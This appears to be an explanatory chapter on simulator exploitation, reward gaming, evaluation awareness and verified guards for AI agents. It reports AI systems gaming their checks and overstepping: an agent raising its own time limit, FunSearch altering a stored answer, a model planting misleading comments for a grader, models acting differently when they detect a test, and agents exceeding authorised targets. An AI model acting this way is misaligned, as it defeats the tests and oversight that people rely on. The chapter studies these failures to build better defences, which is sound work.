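If a tank model leaves out rain, a controller that an engineer wrote by hand will run into the mistake only by accident. But an agent that tries many behaviours and keeps whatever scores well tends to find the mistakes that raise its score. *Simulator exploitation* is behaviour that scores well because the simulator is wrong. The navigation agents that took shortcuts by sliding along simulated walls were exploiting a *simulator artefact*, a feature of the simulator's behaviour that the real system doesn't share.

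Other faults can also lead to a high score and a bad result, and they need different repairs.

An agent can exploit a badly written reward even in an accurate simulator. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a small grid with four patches of dirt, a bin, and a sensor that counts the cells without visible dirt. An agent trained on the sensor's count covered two patches with rugs and delivered nothing to the bin. A real rug would also hide dirt from a real sensor, so a more accurate simulator wouldn't help. Osei instead changed the reward to penalize covering dirt or failing to deliver it, and added demonstrations of proper cleaning. The retrained agent covered no patches and delivered two of the four to the bin.

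A policy overfits when it relies on details of its training cases that don't hold in new ones. If a tank simulator replays one recorded week of demand, the agent may learn to pump just before noon on Tuesday because users drew 2 units then. The simulator is right about that week, and training on more weeks of records would help.

An agent can also tamper with the program that scores it. In FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, a language model writes programs to solve mathematical problems and another program checks the results. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that FunSearch found where the correct answer was stored in memory and altered it to make the answer easier to reach. The fix is to keep the scoring program where the agent can't access it.

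Running the same behaviour in the real system helps to distinguish these faults. If the real score is also high but the result is bad, the reward is wrong. If the real score drops, the cause may be overfitting or simulator exploitation. An overfitted policy also does badly on new simulated cases, while an exploit usually keeps working on them.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives each of its small test worlds a reward that the agent sees and a hidden function that measures what the designers want. A difference between the two reveals a badly written reward. It can't reveal an error in the simulator, because both functions use the same simulated states.

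### Why search finds the errors

Suppose 1,000 policies are equally good in the real tank, and the simulator's score for each is off by an independent random error. The errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Whoever picks the policy with the best score is picking the largest error, and on average

$$E[\max(\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_{1000})] \approx 3.24.$$

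The best-looking policy is therefore overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations, even though the simulator is right on average about any policy that somebody names in advance. The agent doesn't need to know that it is in a simulator for this to happen. (Agents that do recognise a test raise further problems.)

If the simulator's errors are normally distributed, overrating grows only slowly as an agent searches more policies. The simulator overrates the best of 10 policies by about 1.5 standard deviations and the best of a million by about 4.9. But software bugs rarely behave like normal errors, because most policies never trigger a given bug and a few gain a lot from it. If one policy in 10,000 triggers a bug that beats every legitimate score, a search through 1,000 random policies has about a 10% chance of finding it, and a search through 100,000 is almost certain to find it.

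Policies also differ in real quality, so choosing the one with the highest simulated score usually gives a better policy than choosing at random. If real quality and the simulator's errors are both normally distributed with the same spread, the highest-scoring of 1,000 policies is about 2.3 standard deviations better than average, and its score overstates its quality by another 2.3.

Errors can also be correlated across policies. Any part of the error that all policies share makes every score too high or too low, but doesn't affect which policy wins. With a correlation of 0.75 between any two policies' errors, the overrating caused by selection falls by half, to about 1.6. The problem is worse when only similar policies have similar errors. Training usually changes a policy in small steps that raise its score, so if an error grows gradually, training can follow it to a policy that a random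 search would almost never find.

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call the overrating the simulation optimisation bias. Let $J(\theta, \xi)$ be the score of a policy with settings $\theta$ in a world with physical parameters $\xi$, such as mass and friction. A developer who doesn't know $\xi$ draws $n$ possible values and picks the policy with the best average score. The bias is

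$$E\left[\max_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(\theta, \xi_i)\right] - \max_\theta E[J(\theta, \xi)] \ge 0.$$

The first term is the winning score the developer can expect to see, and the second is the best average score any policy achieves over all possible worlds. The first can't be smaller than the second, because the developer chooses $\theta$ after drawing the sample and can fit it to the sample's peculiarities. Drawing more values shrinks the bias.

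A stronger agent may find errors that weaker ones missed. In the dungeon game NetHack, researchers tasked agents with reaching a character called the Oracle, several levels down. One agent passed the test for success 40% of the time, which was unprecedented. Dharna and colleagues report that it stayed on the first level and ate a hallucinogenic mould, which made monsters look like other characters, until one looked like the Oracle. The error was in the test for success, not in the game's rules, but errors in a simulator can also go unnoticed because no agent has yet searched well enough to find them.

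### The tank that can't spill

Suppose an agent trains in the capped model of the tank, which discards any surplus water. The agent earns 1 point for each unit it pumps and loses 10 for each unit that goes over the rim. This penalty makes the reward reasonable, because without it the agent would gain points by flooding the real tank too. But no water goes over the rim in the simulator, so the agent is never penalized and learns to run the pump without stopping, which earns 2 points per step. The original controller only replaces what the users draw, so it earns about 1 point per step if draws of 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely.

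The new policy soon fills the real tank to the rim and then spills an average of 1 unit per step. It scores about −8 points per step.

An exhaustive check of this model wouldn't catch the problem. If an engineer asks whether water ever rises above the rim, the checker visits every reachable state, finds none above 10, and reports that the policy is safe. The proof is correct, but it would work for any policy, because the model has no state that represents a spill. In general, if $S$ is the set of states in the model and $B$ is the set of bad states, every policy passes when $S \cap B$ is empty, and the proof is called *vacuous*.

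The tank's original safety property, that the level is never 0 or 10, would have caught this policy, because the model does include a full tank. The checker would have reported the run 6, 8, 10. An engineer who can't model a harm directly can sometimes forbid a state that comes before it.

The same thing can happen with software agents. In the fictional company whose simulators refuse every request to change data, no agent ever deletes a customer's record, even if it tries to at every step. If a model of an email system records only whether a message was sent, it can't show that an agent sent one to the wrong person.

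Something similar happened with a real fusion reactor. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller that learned to keep the reactor's plasma stable with magnetic coils, including some meant for another purpose. Using those coils put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The controller had no information about strain, so a check limited to the same information would have found nothing wrong. Physicists who saw the results asked the team not to use that strategy again. The team removed the repurposed coils from the controller's actions and retrained it, and the new controller worked without straining the machine.

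Two simple tests can help detect a vacuous proof. The first is to try to describe an example of the harm using only the model's variables, which is impossible for the capped tank. The second is to replace the agent with one that may take any action at any time, and run the check again. If the property still holds, the proof does not depend on what the agent does. That may be fine, since a real tank with a large enough overflow drain is safe under any controller, but someone should be able to identify the drain or other feature that makes the system safe. Neither test helps with a harm that nobody has thought of.

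### Documented cases

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them newly documented and told by the researchers involved. The collection describes how people found exploitation and what happened after they tried to fix it. Because the cases were chosen for being surprising, they don't show how common exploitation is.

The best-known case is in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), in which two teams of agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator with movable boxes and ramps. In early versions, the playing area had no edge, so hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers stopped this by adding boundaries and a penalty for going too far out, but the agents went on to exploit other errors.

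In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Baker and colleagues thought that would be the last new strategy. But after 380 million games, the seekers learned to use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, grab the box, and ride it to the shelter. This worked because agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders learned to limit this exploit, without any repair to the simulator, by locking every box before they built a shelter, though teams of one or two often ran out of time. Hiders also got rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at an angle that sent them through the wall. OpenAI, where most of the team worked, wrote afterwards that agents exploit their environment or its physics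 "quite often".

In a project based on the strategy game StarCraft II, agents controlled small armies and their scores rose as expected. When the researchers watched them play, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area in which the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought the battle. The researchers changed what happened at the boundary so the built-in AI no longer stepped in.

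Learned simulators also have errors. In 2018, researchers trained an agent entirely inside a neural network that imitated the game Doom, where monsters throw fireballs at the player. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the fireballs from forming, but these movements don't work in the real game. The agent could also read the network's internal state, which made the errors easier to find. The researchers explained that such agents usually end up in situations far from the network's training data, where its predictions are wrong.

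*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), an earlier catalogue, includes errors in the arithmetic of physics simulators. One simulator used Euler's method, which calculates each step as if speeds and forces stayed constant during it. This worked well for typical motion. But when a weight bouncing on a spring is simulated with 63 Euler steps per bounce, its energy grows by about 1% at every step and nearly doubles with each bounce. A simulated creature that vibrates in the right way could therefore get energy from nothing. Another simulator saved computing time by taking longer steps for creatures with fewer cells, so it simulated them less accurately.

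Language-model agents have exploited test environments mainly by writing or changing code. The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that runs machine-learning experiments, had a two-hour time limit. When its experiments took too long, it sometimes tried to change the limit instead of making the code faster, and once it raised the limit to four hours. More recently, Rodionov's agent apparently opened a second copy of its puzzle game.

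A language model that simulates part of the environment can also be exploited. In another project that Dharna and colleagues describe, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second sorted them by the skills they required. The first began adding comments saying that simple puzzles required advanced skills, and the second sorted the puzzles by these comments. The researchers stopped this by showing the second model only the code. If a language model simulates an agent's tools, the agent might exploit it in the same way by writing that a payment has already gone through.

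In several of these cases the score looked like success, and the researchers found the problem by looking at what the agent did. This gets harder when an agent produces more behaviour than people can watch.

### How well the remedies work

The best-tested remedy is *domain randomisation*, which trains an agent in many versions of the simulator with different masses, delays and other parameters. A policy that depends on one exact value does badly in most versions. Muratore and colleagues tested this on two real balancing devices, with 40 trials per policy on the first and 10 on the second. Most policies trained with randomisation worked on the real devices. Policies trained on a single model solved the task in simulation but failed in all but 2 real trials on the first device and in every trial on the second.

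If a developer averages each policy's score over 25 simulators with independent errors, the overrating from selection in the earlier example falls from 3.2 standard deviations to about 0.65. Errors that all the simulators share don't average out. If these account for half the variance, the overrating stays above about 2.3, however many simulators the developer adds. For example, a thousand versions of the capped tank with different pumps and users would all discard the surplus, and the agent would still learn to leave the pump on.

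Choosing the range of variation is also difficult. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop* (2018), a robot had to open a drawer in a cabinet whose position varied. More variation made the learned policies more cautious, and with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, no learned policy could open the drawer. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) found that drawing parameters evenly from the whole range gave unpredictable results on real robot arms. Policies trained with more carefully chosen parameters performed as well or better and were more consistent.

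If the training range misses the true value, the policy can be dangerous. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) describes walking robots that tipped over because the training range set their load too high, and others that slipped because it set friction too high. Neither problem was visible in their simulation scores.

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) gives a theoretical guarantee. If the set of simulators is finite or varies smoothly enough, the best policy for the whole set loses only $o(H)$ in the real environment compared with the best possible policy, where $H$ is the number of steps. The average loss per step therefore shrinks towards zero over long runs. Because the guarantee limits only the total loss in performance, an agent that floods the tank once at the start and never again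 would still meet it.

Another remedy is to penalise uncertain predictions. A developer trains several models on the same data and lowers the score of any action for which their predictions differ, so the agent has a reason to stay where the predictions match. This suits cases like Doom, where the errors lie far from the training data. It doesn't help with the capped tank if none of the models has a variable for spilled water, because they will all predict that nothing spills.

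Fixing errors after somebody found them ended the specific exploits in the StarCraft case and the first hide-and-seek case, but developers learn little from such fixes about the errors that remain. They can find some errors before using the simulator to check anything, by training an agent to get the highest score it can, watching what it does, and fixing the simulator. This exposes only errors that raise the score, and somebody still has to recognise them. An engineer who saw an agent pumping water into a full tank would probably question where the water was going.

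A second simulator can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. The winner's score in the second simulator is then right on average, as long as nobody used that simulator to choose the winner. Comparing scores across two simulators exposed some of the agents for four-legged robots, but it barely helped with the smart lights because both simulators made the same mistakes. A developer who keeps submitting policies until one passes in both simulators is also selecting for policies that benefit from errors in both.

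Muratore and colleagues build a similar comparison into training. They train a candidate policy on one set of randomised simulators, then train several other policies on fresh sets and measure how much better these do than the candidate on the fresh sets. If the difference is too large, they train a new candidate on more simulators. When training stops, they have an approximate upper limit on how much performance the candidate is likely to lose in another simulator drawn from the same distribution. The limit applies to the real device only if the device could plausibly have come from that distribution.

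### Does exhaustive modelling remove the problem?

If a model is accurate and a checker covers every reachable state, search has no errors to exploit and no policy can pass by luck. Exhaustive modelling therefore removes the problem for chess, or for a program whose language has exact rules, as long as the property being checked can express the harm. For a real tank, it removes the errors that come from testing only a sample of runs, but not the errors in the model.

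Some of those errors are harmless for a safety check. If the model lets users draw up to 3 units and real users never draw more than 2, a policy that passes has been tested against larger draws than it will face. The dangerous errors are omissions, such as the missing rain or the missing spill. An agent that searches for a high score can move towards them even when its policy has a valid proof.

Suppose the agent earns a point for each unit it pumps, and a checker accepts only policies that keep the level above 0 and below 10. The model has no rain. The accepted policy that pumps the most is to pump whenever the level is 7 or lower. The level then settles between 6 and 9, and the same proof works as for the range from 3 to 6. Because the tank is three units fuller than under the original controller, the agent earns three extra points in total, however long it runs. But a single unit of rain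 can now raise the level from 9 to 10 and cause an overflow, which took four units under the original controller.

Testing on real equipment doesn't remove the problem either, because the test site may differ from the place where people use the result. Dharna and colleagues retell a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to build an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, on a real circuit board without capacitors. One circuit got a nearly perfect score by acting as a radio receiver and amplifying signals from computers in the laboratory instead of producing its own.

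## Agents that can tell the sandbox from the real world

The circuit that worked as a radio depended on signals from its laboratory but could not recognise the laboratory, whereas a language-model agent may recognise that it is in a test. That is a reason to trust the test result less.

1. A test shows what an agent does in situations that resemble the sandbox.
2. The agent can distinguish those situations from real use, and sometimes does.
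3. When it does, it behaves differently.

If all three are true, good behaviour in the sandbox is weaker evidence about behaviour outside it than it seems. Suppose every simulated run of the tank is dated 1 January. A controller that follows the original rule on that date and never pumps on any other would pass every run, then let the real tank run dry on 2 January. It would also pass an exhaustive check, because every state in the model has the same date.

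The first premise is true of all tests, and it can cause problems even if the agent doesn't recognise the sandbox. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in ways the company's earlier evaluations hadn't captured.

The other two premises can be put in numbers. Suppose an agent takes a share $r$ of test cases to be tests, and a share $f$ of real cases. It misbehaves at a rate $b_1$ when it takes a case to be a test and $b_0$ when it doesn't. If the cases are otherwise alike, the real rate of misbehaviour exceeds the tested rate by

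$$(r-f)(b_0-b_1).$$

With $r=80\%$, $f=5\%$, $b_1=1\%$ and $b_0=10\%$, testers would measure a rate of 2.8%, while users would experience about 9.6%. If either factor is zero, the test gives the right rate. If the agent behaves worse in tests, perhaps because nothing there seems to have real consequences, the test overstates the danger.

### Ability to tell

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models 746 records of conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each record came from a test. They measured the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test record as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did best in its family.

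Some of this ability comes only from recognizing what exam questions look like. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 smaller open models, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in earlier work. When the researchers used test and real prompts that each came in both benchmark and casual styles, the best score fell to 0.622, and one model's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508. Developers can remove this cue by changing a test's format, but the remaining ability is harder to remove.

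### Recognition without a prompt

A model that can identify a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise. The best-known early measurement of how often a model does so unprompted comes from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In September 2025 they reported that during part of the training of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%.

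In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) add that this share stayed at zero in capability tests, but that a broader kind of reasoning, which they call metagaming, increased in both. Metagaming is reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the work when this isn't part of the task's story. A model can do this without forming a view on whether the situation is a test.

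The choice of measure therefore makes a large difference. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) applied three measures to another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

| Measure | In tests | In real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The reasoning says it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
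| The reasoning contains metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

For alignment tests, $r$ could thus be anywhere from about 1% to almost 100%, depending on what counts as recognition.

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, describe a similar trend in 2026. In May, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 reported "concerning hints" of awareness. In June, the card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models, and the card for Claude Mythos 5 added that such awareness is not always stated.

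Researchers look for unspoken awareness of being tested in a model's activations, the numbers that its network computes while it runs. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs that the model privately considered it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. Of individual turns, 6.5% showed awareness only in the activations, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both, so someone who read only the text would have missed most of them.

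But measurements of activations are uncertain too. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open models and found a direction in each model's activations that separated test prompts from real ones fairly well. Within a single set of test prompts, though, each direction was hardly better than a random one at predicting which answers would mention a test. The directions may track something other than awareness, such as prompt style.

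Measuring awareness in the text is also difficult. Another language model scored answers from the trained versions of one model family, Olmo 3, on a scale from 0 to 3, with instructions to choose the lower score if in doubt. It found some sign of awareness in about 3% to 6% of the answers. When Heidari and colleagues had the same answers scored from 0 to 100, 57% to 67% got a score above zero. A rate of spoken awareness means little unless the developer also reports how the judge was instructed.

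### Changed behaviour

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test and acting on that recognition. It uses the term "oversight gaming" only when a model acts on its metagaming in a way that would undermine the meaning of the result. Evidence on how often recognition changes behaviour is mixed.

In the work by Apollo Research and OpenAI, reasoning about being in a test made models take covert actions less often. Heidari and colleagues also cite a study by Aranguri and Bloom in which such reasoning made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. Another study they cite, by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, found that it had little effect on open models. An outside evaluator once declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

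The results may conflict partly because writing "this is a test" has little effect of its own on what a model does. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) found the 5,000 neurons (single units in the network) whose activity changed most when models wrote such sentences. When they held those neurons at their usual values, the share of answers that mentioned a test fell from 12.6%–51.8% to 1.4% or less. One model, QwQ-32B, also refused fewer harmful requests, even where it had never mentioned a test. The missing sentences explained only 4% to 10% of that drop, and about half came from the same neurons contributing directly to refusal. An experimenter who suppresses awareness this way may therefore weaken refusals directly and mistake the result for an effect of awareness.

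Anthropic reports that inhibiting Claude Opus 4.6's representations of being in a test modestly increased its cooperation with misuse and had limited effects elsewhere (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*, 2026). This could mean that the model behaves worse in real use than in tests. It could also mean that the model spots harmful requests partly by suspecting a test, in which case it would also do so with real users.

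Agents that recognise a test don't always behave better. Nayan and colleagues sent harmful requests to 35 open models, which complied with 18.0% of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the models were told that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2% when they were told that the situation was real. In Schoen and Nitishinskaya's data, metagaming occurred alongside both good and bad behaviour. In one test, in which o3 could falsify logs, later training cut metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% of cases and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or only stopped writing the reasoning down.

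The second premise is well supported for alignment tests of frontier models. The third holds for some models and some behaviours, and nobody has a reliable estimate of $b_0-b_1$ for a current frontier model. To measure it directly, a tester would need cases in which the model misbehaves without suspecting a test, which ordinary tests don't provide.

### Tests built from real conversations

An agent can't recognise tests better than the best possible detector with the same information. If the sandbox and the real world gave an agent the same information equally often, its behaviour would on average be the same in both. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI try to get close to this by building tests from past conversations.

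Researchers take a random sample of real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The candidate model writes the next reply. Automated graders look for new kinds of misbehaviour and count known kinds, such as deceiving a user about the use of a tool. The resulting rates forecast how often the model will misbehave after release, and the same graders later check the forecast against real conversations. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

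When the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. That comparison covers only the kinds of misbehaviour that both methods include. Across all kinds, the simulation was right 84% of the time. Most of its predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

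For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation helped mainly where rates changed. The largest error was in forecasting how often the model would use the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real set-ups, and estimate that without these differences the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

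On all three measures in the table above, GPT-5.2's rates in the simulation were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real conversations. This is a large improvement over ordinary tests, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations, whereas in a real forecast a new model continues conversations that an older one began. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a conversation affects how test-like it appears, even after they replaced the last nine messages. The comparison also depends on one detector, and a more capable model might notice differences that GPT-5.2 missed.

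Agents that use tools are harder to simulate. The candidate can't act on live systems because it might cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools, and gave it the original record, a copy of the code as it was at the time, past tool responses and access to read-only network services. When GPT-5.4 had to identify which of two continuations was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have these resources, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time.

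The method can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including it. Old conversations also can't show what users will ask once a model has new tools. The forecast for some kinds of misbehaviour relies on the model's written reasoning, which may become less informative. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

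### One agent or every agent

Even a perfect simulation of this kind only measures how one agent behaves. In a typical result from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra (2026), the previous model went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when faced with a difficult or impossible task, and Astra did so in none. If Astra recognised the test, Astra's result may not hold elsewhere. If the sandbox had no route to any other target, the figure would be zero for every agent, whether or not it recognised the test, as long as the isolation worked.

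The same contrast exists between proofs. Let $I$ be a set of safe tank levels, $f(s,a,e)$ the next level after action $a$ and draw $e$, and $\pi$ the controller's rule. A proof about one controller shows that

$$f(s,\pi(s),e)\in I \quad\text{for every level } s \text{ in } I \text{ and every draw } e.$$

This is fine for the original controller, whose rule takes up one line and uses only the level. But nobody can write down the full rule of a language-model agent, which may respond to the date or to anything else in its input. A proof about every agent leaves out $\pi$ and lists the permitted actions $A(s)$ at each level:

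$$f(s,a,e)\in I \quad\text{for every } s \text{ in } I,\ \text{every } a \text{ in } A(s) \text{ and every } e.$$

For the tank, a guard between the agent and the pump can enforce the following list.

| Level | What the guard permits |
|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | The pump must run |
| 3 to 7 | The agent chooses |
| 8 or 9 | The pump must stay off |

With the pump on at level 7, the next level is at most 9. With it off at level 3, the next level is at least 1. The other cases also stay between 1 and 9, so the tank never runs dry or overflows, whichever agent is in charge. If the controller that stops pumping on 2 January lets the level fall to 2, the guard switches the pump on. The proof assumes nothing about the agent except that it can't bypass the guard, but it does assume that the model accurately represents the pump, the users and the sensor.

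The guard also blocks actions that would often have been harmless. For example, it never allows the pump to stay off at level 2, even though the tank would empty only if users drew 2 units. As uncertainty grows, the guard must block more actions. If the sensor may be wrong by 1 unit in either direction, a guard that uses only the current reading can leave the choice to the agent at three readings instead of five. With an error of up to 2 units, it can do so at only one reading. With an error of up to 3, no such guard is possible, because a reading of 5 could mean a level of 2, where the pump must run, or 8, where it must stay off. Similarly, far fewer encounters could be proved safe when the ACAS X proof allowed for pilots who dive after an instruction to climb.

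A guard can limit an agent much more in office software. If it can't distinguish a justified refund from an unjustified one, it has to block both or send every refund to a person, however good the agent's judgement is. The guard also doesn't make the agent useful. An agent that pumps only when the guard forces it to could leave the tank with between 1 and 4 units all year without breaking a rule, so operators still need to test how well it does the job. If the agent recognises those tests and does worse afterwards, users may get poor service, but the tank won't run dry.

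## When a proof about the sandbox holds in the world

The proof about the guarded tank covers every agent, but only in a model of the tank. To conclude that the real tank never overflows or runs dry, engineers need further premises, any of which can be false even if the proof is correct.

### From the model to the real tank

Let $s$ be a state of the model and $w$ the whole situation in the world, including the water, the pipes, the weather and the people. Let $\rho(w,s)$ mean that $s$ is a true description of $w$, $C(s)$ that $s$ is acceptable, and $\mathit{Safe}(w)$ that $w$ is safe. For the original controller, which pumps at level 4 or lower, $\rho(w,s)$ means that the tank holds $s$ units of water, $C(s)$ means that $s$ is between 3 and 6, and $\mathit{Safe}(w)$ means that the users have water and the tank isn't overflowing.

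The argument from the model to the world has six premises.

1. Proof: in the model, every starting state is acceptable, and every step from an acceptable state leads to an acceptable state.
2. Start: when the real system starts, some starting state of the model describes it.
3. Fidelity: if $s$ describes $w$, and the world moves to $w'$ while the agent takes a listed action and the checked program runs, then the model allows a step from $s$ to some $s'$ that describes $w'$.
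4. Adequacy: if an acceptable state describes $w$, then $w$ is safe.
5. Isolation: the agent affects the world only through actions that the model lists.
6. Execution: the program that runs is the program that the engineers checked.

The conclusion follows by induction. Suppose that after $n$ steps an acceptable state $s_n$ describes the world $w_n$. Isolation and execution ensure that the next real step is of the kind that fidelity covers. By fidelity, the model has a step to a state $s_{n+1}$ that describes $w_{n+1}$, and by the proof, $s_{n+1}$ is acceptable. In symbols,

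$$\rho(w_n,s_n)\wedge C(s_n)\;\Rightarrow\;\rho(w_{n+1},s_{n+1})\wedge C(s_{n+1}).$$

The start premise and the proof give the case $n=0$, so after any number of steps, some acceptable state describes the world. Adequacy then implies that the world is always safe.

Suppose rain now adds 1 unit per step while nobody draws water. The tank rises from 6 to 10 and overflows in four steps. The proof contains no error, but fidelity fails at the first step, because with the pump off at level 6 the model allows only 4, 5 and 6, and the tank holds 7. After that step the argument supports no conclusion about the tank, even though the tank doesn't overflow until three steps later.

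The other premises can fail just as easily. If somebody drained the tank for cleaning before the controller started, the start premise is false. If the outlet pipe sits 4 units above the bottom, the users get no water at level 3, so adequacy is false even though the model describes the level perfectly. Isolation fails if the controller also has the password for a drain valve, and execution fails if the engineers install a later version that pumps at level 8 or lower. (A real pump also never adds exactly 2 units, so in practice the proof needs a margin for small errors.)

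### Which statements carry over

A model that meets the fidelity premise allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. Researchers call such a model an over-approximation, or a sound abstraction, of the real system. A proof that something never happens in the model also holds for the real system. If the real tank could get into a bad situation, the model would have a matching run to an unacceptable state, and the proof shows that it has none. The model's extra behaviour can only cause false alarms, as when an engineer merged levels 0 to 3 and the checker reported a danger that didn't exist.

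Other kinds of statement may not carry over.

A "can reach" statement that is true in the model can be false in the world if the model allows behavior that the real system doesn't. The tank model lets users draw nothing, so the level can rise from 4 to 6 in one step. If real users always draw at least 1 unit, the model is still sound, but a real tank that starts at 4 never gets above 5. An engineer who needs to know that the real tank can fill to 6 can't learn this from the model, but one real run that reaches 6 would show it.

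An "eventually" statement proved in the model can fail in the world if the real system stops early. Suppose the tank is closed to users while a program fills it from level 2 to level 6, adding 2 units per step. In the model, the level always reaches 6, but the real program crashes at level 4. Every step it took matches a step in the model, and the level never exceeds 6, yet it never reaches 6. To carry the "eventually" statement over, somebody has to show separately that the real program keeps taking steps and that the world meets any fairness assumption in the proof.

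A proof of secrecy in the model can fail in the world even when the model allows everything the real system does, because secrecy depends on which runs look alike to an observer. Suppose a status light hangs on the waterworks' fence. The model's author doesn't know how the light works, so the model lets it be on or off at any step, and a passer-by in the model learns nothing from it about whether a household is using water. The real light comes on exactly when the household draws water, so a real passer-by can learn this from the light.

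This limits what a proof can guarantee about an agent that handles private data. "The agent never sends the passport to anyone except the consulate" is a "never" statement, so a proof of it in the sandbox also holds in the world. "Nobody can work out where the family is going from what the agent does" is a secrecy statement, which needs a different kind of proof.

### A proof for every tool call

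*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies the transfer argument to AI agents that make payments, book services and send documents. Its framework, PC2, builds on proof-carrying code, a 1990s method in which a program comes with a proof of its safety that the recipient checks before running the program. In PC2, each action comes with a proof.

The people involved first write a contract with clauses that must always hold, such as a budget, and a list of the tools the agent may use. Each tool $T$ comes with a model $D_T(i,s,s')$, which is true when using $T$ with input $i$ in state $s$ may lead to state $s'$. The model covers states during the call as well as the final one.

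1. The agent requests a tool call and attaches a proof written in a formal language.
2. The Airlock, a sandbox that is the agent's only route to the outside, writes down the statement that the agent has to prove.
3. A small program checks the proof.
4. If the proof is correct, the Airlock performs the call. Otherwise nothing runs, and the agent gets an error message and can try again.

The agent may see only part of the state, which the contract calls its view, $v$. The proof must cover every acceptable state that would look the same to the agent:

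$$\forall s\;\Big[\mathrm{View}(s)=v \wedge C(s) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists s'\,D_T(i,s,s')\;\wedge\;\forall s'\,\big(D_T(i,s,s')\Rightarrow C(s')\big)\Big].$$

The last part requires every possible result to be acceptable. The part with $\exists$ requires the model to list at least one result. Without this requirement, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass vacuously, like the proof about the tank that couldn't spill.

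If the clause requires the tank's level to stay between 1 and 9, an agent that sees a level of 7 can prove that pumping is acceptable, because the next level will be 7, 8 or 9. At level 8 no proof exists, because pumping could raise the level to 10. An agent that sees only "between 6 and 8" can't prove that pumping is acceptable even if the level is really 6, because for all it knows the level is 8.

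The world also changes while the agent is thinking, so the Airlock regularly runs a control step of its own. In the tank, this step would switch the pump on at level 1 or 2, as the guard did. The agent's proof must still hold after a stated number of control steps, because more steps may run before the Airlock finishes checking it.

The clause has to leave the control step enough margin to act in time. Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that runs cloud computing jobs on a budget of 100 euros. The jobs cost 2 euros a minute and take up to 5 minutes to stop, so the control step can't act in time once the bill reaches 99 euros. The clause therefore has to reserve 10 euros while the jobs run.

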